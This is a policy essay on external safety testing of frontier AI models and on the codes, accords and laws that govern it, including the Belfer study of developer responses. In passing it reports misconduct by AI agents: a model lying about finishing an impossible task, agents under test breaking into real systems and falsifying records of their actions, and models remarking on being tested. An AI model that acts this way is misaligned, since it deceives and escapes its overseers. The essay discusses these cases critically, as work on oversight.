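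The developer usually rates the severity of each finding. Google DeepMind lets its outside testers choose their own methods, but according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the company's own experts reviewed the model's outputs, rated how harmful they were and wrote the reports. Using one team keeps the ratings consistent, but it lets the company close a finding by rating it low. Testers could attach their own ratings, so that the developer would have to explain any difference.

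Fixes cost money and can inconvenience users, which is another reason for delay. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards against hacking block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards can also get in the way of harmless users, who may retry their request on a less capable model. Blocking only the reported prompt is a tempting shortcut because it is cheaper and annoys fewer customers.

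OpenAI says in the same card that it reproduces, mitigates and retests jailbreaks as people report them. It also spent more than 700,000 GPU hours, equivalent to running one GPU for about 80 years, on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. These are signs of serious effort, but outsiders can't tell from them whether a particular fix worked.

OpenAI blamed the failed GPT-5.5 retest on a configuration problem in the version it had given UK AISI, but The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* says the problem was in the deployed version. A faulty public version might have left customers with weaker safeguards, while a faulty test copy would only have spoiled the test. OpenAI reports that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from its other outside red-teaming campaigns, but it gives no such result for UK AISI's attack.

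*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a more formal procedure. The company would document what it did about a problem and why, and send this to its outside assessor and to the body that oversees assessors. The assessor would then retest the system, as thoroughly as the problem warrants, and check whether the fix had made anything related worse.

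Retesting GPT-5.5 only on synthetic requests would have missed a decline in how it handled hacking-related requests. On difficult requests drawn from real use, it complied with OpenAI's policy 92.8% of the time, down from 96.4% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, so its failure rate doubled. On synthetic requests, it did slightly better than the older model, at 97.5% against 97.3%.

### Time to fix and time to warn

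Software security customarily uses coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and the two agree on a date for making it public, often about 90 days later. The deadline gives the maker a reason to fix the flaw quickly, particularly if the finder will publish whether or not the fix is ready.

Waiting is also risky, since somebody else may find the same flaw. If the chance of a criminal finding it is 2% each week, the chance is about 23% over 13 weeks and about 65% over a year. The weekly risk is presumably higher for a jailbreak that took experts six hours to find than for one that took them six months, which is an argument for giving the first a shorter deadline.

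When a model runs on the developer's servers, a repair can reach every customer at once, whereas ordinary software often stays vulnerable until its users install an update. This favours short deadlines for making a flaw public after it is reported to the developer. If a model's weights are public, nobody can recall it, so a long wait for the developer's fix does little for people who already run a copy. An early warning would at least let them add a filter of their own.

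Some attacks work on several companies' models. If a researcher tells only one company, its rivals' customers remain exposed, and the first company to publish a fix may alert attackers to the weakness in the other models. To prevent this, the researcher would have to warn every affected company and get them to agree on a publication date, but each additional company told makes a leak more likely. This coordination is especially hard for researchers with no contract or contact at any of the companies. Yet *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, argues that such independent researchers can respond quickly to emerging problems, and that they are overlooked in policy debates focused on testing before release.

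The public can get a warning without the details, as it did with GPT-5.5's universal jailbreak. *Key Institutional Considerations* also proposes giving a business that uses the model its own version of the findings, which would show how the model performs in that business's setting without revealing the developer's trade secrets.

### What a usable report contains

Readers of a test report need to know which version the testers examined, what access they had, how hard they tried to bring out its abilities, how uncertain the result is and what the test could not show. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting results both with and without safeguards. It found that outside testers mostly examined models with the safeguards on.

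The hacking results in the GPT-5.5 card show why margins of error matter when comparing models. On UK AISI's expert-level tasks, with five attempts per task, GPT-5.5 scored 90.5% and GPT-5.4 scored 71.4%, with margins of error of 12.9 and 19.8 percentage points. These figures are consistent with a set of only 21 tasks, of which GPT-5.5 solved 19 and GPT-5.4 solved 15. UK AISI judged GPT-5.5's lead over the other models to be within the margin of error.

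UK AISI also disclosed its computing budget and noted that the model was still improving when it reached that limit, so the scores are probably an underestimate.

The same card is much less complete about some other outside tests:

| Tester | Version tested | Elicitation | Uncertainty | Limits of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Launch checkpoint, and one with fewer refusals | Computing budget and number of attempts | Margins of error | No active defenders, and a larger budget would help |
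| US CAISI | The same two kinds | Partly described | Not stated, and no scores | Not stated |
| Irregular | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Model lacks some skills needed in real attacks |
| Apollo Research | Checkpoint representative of the final model | Not stated | Not stated | Model often remarked on being tested |

Readers of the card learn only that CAISI's hacking specialists saw a "marginal increase" over GPT-5.3-Codex, and can't tell how large it was. CAISI may have had security reasons for withholding its scores, and the testers may have published more elsewhere.

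Other developers' reports have similar gaps. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared three of the most detailed model reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Each report had useful details that the others lacked, but all three were weak on example test questions and elicitation conditions. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports left out important context, such as evaluators' conflicts of interest and level of access.

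Companies release many models without publishing any safety test results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 releases by nine leading Chinese companies between 2021 and mid-September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine had one by launch. The companies may have tested others privately. The total averages about 95 releases per company, so it presumably includes many minor versions that nobody would expect to get a full report.

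### Counting the responses

Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler tried to measure how often companies act on what outsiders find. Their study, the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, came out in November 2026. They collected reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and narrowed them down:

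| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer | 211 |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of these, findings without a specific and proportionate documented response | 154 (86.0%) |

Each of the 211 findings had to be empirical, concern an identifiable model, and describe something that could be a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published safety frameworks. Requiring an identifiable model excludes some potentially serious results. In 2024, for example, the British institute published findings on four leading models without naming them, so nobody could check how their developers responded.

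To count, a company response had to be a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company publicly documented and explicitly attributed to the finding. Casper and colleagues separately documented some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 findings (19%), but only one case involved binding action.

The GPT-5.5 jailbreak shows how these rules might apply. The finding is adverse and concerns a named model. It also plausibly counts as a significant risk, because OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards on a model with this level of hacking ability. OpenAI publicly described its response directly after the finding, which is probably explicit enough as attribution. But it described the response only as "several updates to the safeguard stack". One coder might accept this as a new safeguard, while another might decide that it isn't specific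 enough or doesn't show that the fix was proportionate.

Apollo Research's finding about the same model, GPT-5.5, would be harder to classify. The model lied about having completed an impossible programming task in 29% of Apollo's samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI reports this result without describing a fix. It also reports Apollo's overall conclusion, which was that Apollo had no evidence that GPT-5.5 posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophe from scheming than comparable models. Anyone classifying the finding would have to decide whether the lying was a significant risk in itself.

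### How much the 86% can prove

A company may have acted on an outsider's finding even if no document shows it. It may have fixed the flaw without mentioning it, or announced the fix without crediting the outsider, perhaps because its own staff had already found the problem. OpenAI cites a programme of "internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation" as part of its evidence that GPT-6 Astra resists attacks better than its predecessor. This suggests that the company acted on some outside findings, but the statement would not meet the study's standard because it doesn't link a particular fix to a particular finding.

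A simple calculation shows how much unreported work there would have to be. Companies documented an adequate response to 25 of the 179 findings, or 14%. If d is the share of adequate responses that companies document and attribute, the true share of findings with an adequate response is:

14% / d

If companies documented half of their adequate responses, they responded adequately to 28% of the findings. They responded adequately to more than half of the findings only if they documented fewer than about 28% of their adequate responses. This is quite possible, since companies have had little obligation to credit outsiders, so the study can't establish that companies ignored most findings.

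The headline figure is less sensitive to the coders' judgement. Even if they were too strict in 30 of the 154 cases, 69% of the findings would still lack an adequate documented response. The share would fall below half only if they were too strict in 65 cases. Readers may still want to check individual cases, especially since Casper also contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, which calls for stronger outside assessment.

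The choice of reports may matter more. The study covers only published findings, so it misses problems that testers reported privately and developers fixed before anyone published them, as well as findings that developers kept testers from publishing. The first omission makes companies look worse and the second makes them look better, and outsiders don't know which is larger. Developers also had much less time to respond to reports from August 2026 than to those from 2023, and may have answered some of the older findings by retiring the model.

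The Belfer paper reaches a narrower conclusion, which these objections don't refute. It found limited public evidence that developers consistently respond to outside findings in a way that others can attribute and verify. Even if a developer has fixed a problem, without documentation a customer can't rely on the fix when deciding whether to trust the model, and another tester can't check whether it works.

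They also compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that companies could respond more consistently if there were formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. The response plans that Charnock and colleagues suggest for embedded assessments could also list who is responsible for each recommendation and the deadline for acting on it. Researchers could use these records to repeat the Belfer count with much less guesswork.

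Records would help most with faults that outsiders can retest, such as jailbreaks. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing and verification is ahead of the science, because companies seldom make claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly check. For example, a documented improvement on an alignment test would not show whether the model had only learned to game the test.

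## What codes, laws and pledges require

Developers have mostly decided for themselves whether to let outsiders test their models and what to do about the results. Several codes, pledges and laws now limit that freedom, some only slightly. The table lists five, roughly from weakest to strongest legal force.

| Instrument | Is outside testing required? | Who counts as independent? | Access and time | Who checks, and what follows a breach? |
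|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 code, with reports to the OECD | No, only recommended | Not defined | Not specified | Companies report on themselves; no penalty |
| Companies' safety frameworks | "As appropriate", or similar | The company decides | The company decides | Mostly the company, though California can fine breaches |
| White House accord | An outsider should assess the company's controls | Not defined | Not specified | A committee of the company's board; no penalty |
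| EU Code of Practice | Yes, with two exceptions | Evaluators must be independent and "adequately qualified" | "Appropriate" access, and at least 20 business days for most serious risks | The European Commission, which can fine breaches of the AI Act |
| Illinois law, from 2028 | A yearly audit of compliance, but no test of the model | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | All materials reasonably necessary; no minimum time | The state's Attorney General, with fines of up to $3 million |

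### Reports to the OECD

In March 2024, G7 ministers asked the OECD to develop ways of monitoring how organisations apply the Hiroshima code. According to CAIDP, 20 organisations in ten countries tried out a reporting framework that summer, and it opened in February 2025. The first 17 organisations published their reports on 22 April 2025. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, seven Japanese companies and a preparatory school, but not Meta or xAI. By May 2026, 25 organisations had published reports.

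Each organisation describes how its own practices match the code's eleven actions. Readers can later hold a company to its description of its red-teaming, but the company chooses what to say about how long outside testers had or whether it could veto their findings. In December 2025, G7 ministers asked the OECD to make the reports easier to understand, which would make them easier to compare but not to verify. By March 2026, the OECD was piloting a streamlined version.

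### Companies' own frameworks

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies agreed under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments to publish frameworks explaining how they would manage severe risks. The commitments now matter mainly because of the frameworks that followed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the twelve published by 2025.

The frameworks' wording on outside testing is loose. In the passages Charnock and colleagues quote, Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise external evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises it "when available and feasible". Since each company judges what is appropriate or feasible, it could release a model with no outside testing and still comply, and outsiders could hardly ever show that it had broken its promise.

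The rest of the frameworks are similarly loose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, a category that includes open-ended red-teaming, and seven scored zero on internal audit.

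These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more than it has promised. UK AISI's months of work on OpenAI's safeguards in 2025 went well beyond anything OpenAI's written commitments required. A company can stop such extra work without breaking a promise.

California can fine developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. A developer that promises testers 20 days and gives them 15 has plainly broken its framework, but one that promises testing "as appropriate" and gives them three days probably hasn't.

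### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keeps them from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
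- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company deals with the problems.

On paper, the accord does more than the G7 code to ensure that problems found in testing are fixed, because it makes a particular body responsible for seeing that this happens. But it creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other", while House Speaker Mike Johnson described the commitments as voluntary (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Anthropic's Dario Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating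 ambition*).

The accord originally had no deadlines, but in December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The companies and the task force set no date for the auditors to finish their work.

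The order of these steps is awkward because companies must hire auditors a month before they need to have the standards that the auditors would presumably check. The board committee may then meet on or before the day the standards are due, and may have no audit report to read. Hiring early could still be useful if the auditors get a say in the standards, but they would then be auditing something they had helped write.

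Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. The objection is sound, although Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules on who may provide it. OpenAI has said that its four embedded assessments fulfil its commitments under the accord, and without a definition, critics have no agreed standard for disputing this.

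The accord carries no penalty either. When the task force began work in October, it told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Such political pressure can work quickly, particularly on companies that want government contracts, but it depends on the administration's continued interest.

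A separate executive order from 2 June 2026 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, as Cameron (2026) reports in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. The review is voluntary, and the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). In September, a coalition letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged Trump to release the framework for these reviews. The government has kept it confidential, so outsiders can't tell what a model has to pass.

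### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act is binding, but the detailed duty to use outside testers is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as voluntary. A company that doesn't sign it must still comply with the Act and find another way to show that it does.

Appendix 3.5 of the safety and security chapter in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". Appendix 3.4 covers the resources for evaluations, such as access and time. The chapter applies to models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, and its opening principles describe evaluations as "integral along the entire model lifecycle".

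The wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* summarises two exceptions to the duty to use outside evaluators. A signatory is exempt if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to another model already shown to comply, or if it can't appoint a suitably qualified evaluator.

The first exception saves scarce testers from repeating work on minor updates. But the comparison rests partly on benchmark scores, and two models with similar scores can behave very differently. The second exception is realistic because a suitable evaluator may not exist, but it may apply most often where outside testing is most needed. If only three teams can test for a certain danger and all three are busy, the developer could release the model without any outside test for it.

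Hill's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports that the Commission's AI Office can enforce the Act's rules for new models from August 2026 and for existing models from August 2027. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. To fine a provider, the Commission would have to show a breach of the Act, not just a departure from the Code.

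### The Commission's inquiry and the research exemption

The Commission may make its first serious use of these powers over the summer's incidents, in which models under test broke into real systems. By mid-October, it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month.

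The Next Web also reports that some lawyers argue such tests fall under the law's exemption for research. As adopted in 2024, the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Much may therefore depend on whether a test that was meant to stay in a sandbox but accidentally reached a real company counts as real-world testing. The companies can argue that they never meant to test in the real world, while the Commission can reply that the models acted there and that the owners of the damaged systems had no part in the research.

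The exemption is sensible because without it, developers might need to satisfy a regulator before they could find out whether a model was dangerous. It would be harder to invoke for a model that was already on sale when it was tested. Timing could also hinder the Commission because most of the known incidents happened before its enforcement powers began on 2 August, although the Act's obligations for these models had by then applied for a year.

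If the lawyers are right, the Act would regulate the finished model but not the tests that harmed people. The Code's reference to the "entire model lifecycle" would not bring those tests under the Act, because a voluntary code can't widen the scope of the law it supports.

### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois went further than any other American state by requiring independent audits in Senate Bill 315, a frontier AI law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York have similar laws, but neither requires an independent audit (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

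The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with its rules on safety frameworks and transparency. The requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience working with specialists in the safety of frontier models.

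The independence rule is stricter than anything in the White House accord. A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. It may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on a particular result. The rule clearly excludes an auditor that owns shares in the developer. It is less clear whether the rule excludes an auditor that is a major customer of the developer, as Accenture is of Anthropic, because the Act's definitions do not cover "financial interest". The developer still chooses its auditor, and the audit section has no cooling-off period for people who move between the two. The audit report must disclose conflicts of interest among the people who did the audit.

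Auditors get all the materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. To protect secrets, the developer may require them to read documents on its premises without taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and explain its redactions as far as secrecy allows. It would therefore find it hard to keep an unfavorable report secret, which many private contracts would let it do.

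The law requires a developer to describe in its framework its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to state in its reports on new models the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It does not require outside testing, so a developer could truthfully report that it used no outside evaluators.

Suppose the company with the coding assistant promises outside testing only for models that its own staff consider close to a dangerous threshold, and the staff decide that the assistant is not close. The auditor can check that they followed the procedure and recorded their reasons. If the company's own hacking test was too weak, the auditor may notice, but has no duty to run a better one. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a move from requiring companies to document their processes to requiring them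 to show that the processes work. This move improves accountability, but a process can work as described and still miss the danger.

Most of the summer's incidents would probably not have counted as "critical safety incidents", which developers must report to the state within 72 hours. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Deception counts if a model uses it to subvert the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI's agents might have met that definition, since some used techniques for falsifying the record of their actions, and the test they were taking was of hacking, not deception.

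Only the Attorney General can enforce the law. Latham & Watkins put the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These penalties equal 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue for a company at the revenue threshold, and are trivial for the largest developers. Publicity may deter companies more, especially those that sell to banks, hospitals and governments.

The law also gives some force to voluntary promises. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A false account of red-teaming for biological weapons in a report to the OECD could therefore be illegal in Illinois. The law also protects safety staff from retaliation when they report serious dangers to the authorities. As Latham & Watkins describes it, this protection might not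 cover an employee who faced retaliation for what they told an outside evaluator such as METR.

### Should outside testing be compulsory?

Voluntary rules can take effect sooner than laws. The accord's deadline for hiring auditors is three months after the signing, while Illinois's audit requirement starts almost 18 months after the governor signed the law. A developer that released a new model every ten weeks would release seven in that time. Speed is still a fairly weak argument for the accord, because the companies have promised only to hire auditors soon, not to publish results soon.

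The immaturity of testing methods is a better reason for caution. If lawmakers had required a particular prompt injection benchmark in 2025, developers might still be running it after their models had stopped failing it. Lawmakers can avoid this by requiring outside assessment without prescribing the tests. Illinois, for example, asks auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". But few such standards exist for frontier AI, so an auditor has a lot of freedom to decide what counts as one.

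The shortage of evaluators affects both compulsory and voluntary schemes, but a legal deadline makes it harder to wait for good ones. According to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), the technology trade group CCIA has argued that no credible system of independent audits exists yet. Latham & Watkins, which advises companies on compliance, also expects few candidates. Financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack auditing experience or the independence the law requires. A fixed date can also encourage firms to train evaluators, because they know they will have customers. Desai cites an early example, a joint service from an American accountants' association and AIUC that combines a conventional security audit with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter.

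The case for binding rules rests largely on competition. A developer that gives testers four weeks may lose customers to a rival that gives them four days, and several companies' frameworks measure risk relative to what competitors have already released. A common minimum would reduce that pressure. It would also cover companies that did not volunteer; Microsoft and Amazon, for instance, are not among the accord's six signatories. Pritzker, quoted by Capitol News Illinois, said that the alternative was to "allow a handful of actors to evade accountability". In 2025, CAIDP urged the G7 to turn the Hiroshima principles into enforceable law.

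Objections to binding rules are strongest against laws that fix particular tests or make every release depend on one score. They are much weaker against laws that require developers to give qualified outsiders enough time to test, let them publish, and respond to their findings, because these duties don't depend on a mature science of testing. Companies could object that even these duties cost money and delay releases, but several already promise something similar.

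*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals from members of Congress that would go further: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before every release of an advanced model. If the regulator missed a danger, the government would have approved a dangerous model, so the regulator would need better tests than most of those available today. None of the bills would override stronger state laws, so Illinois could keep its audits.
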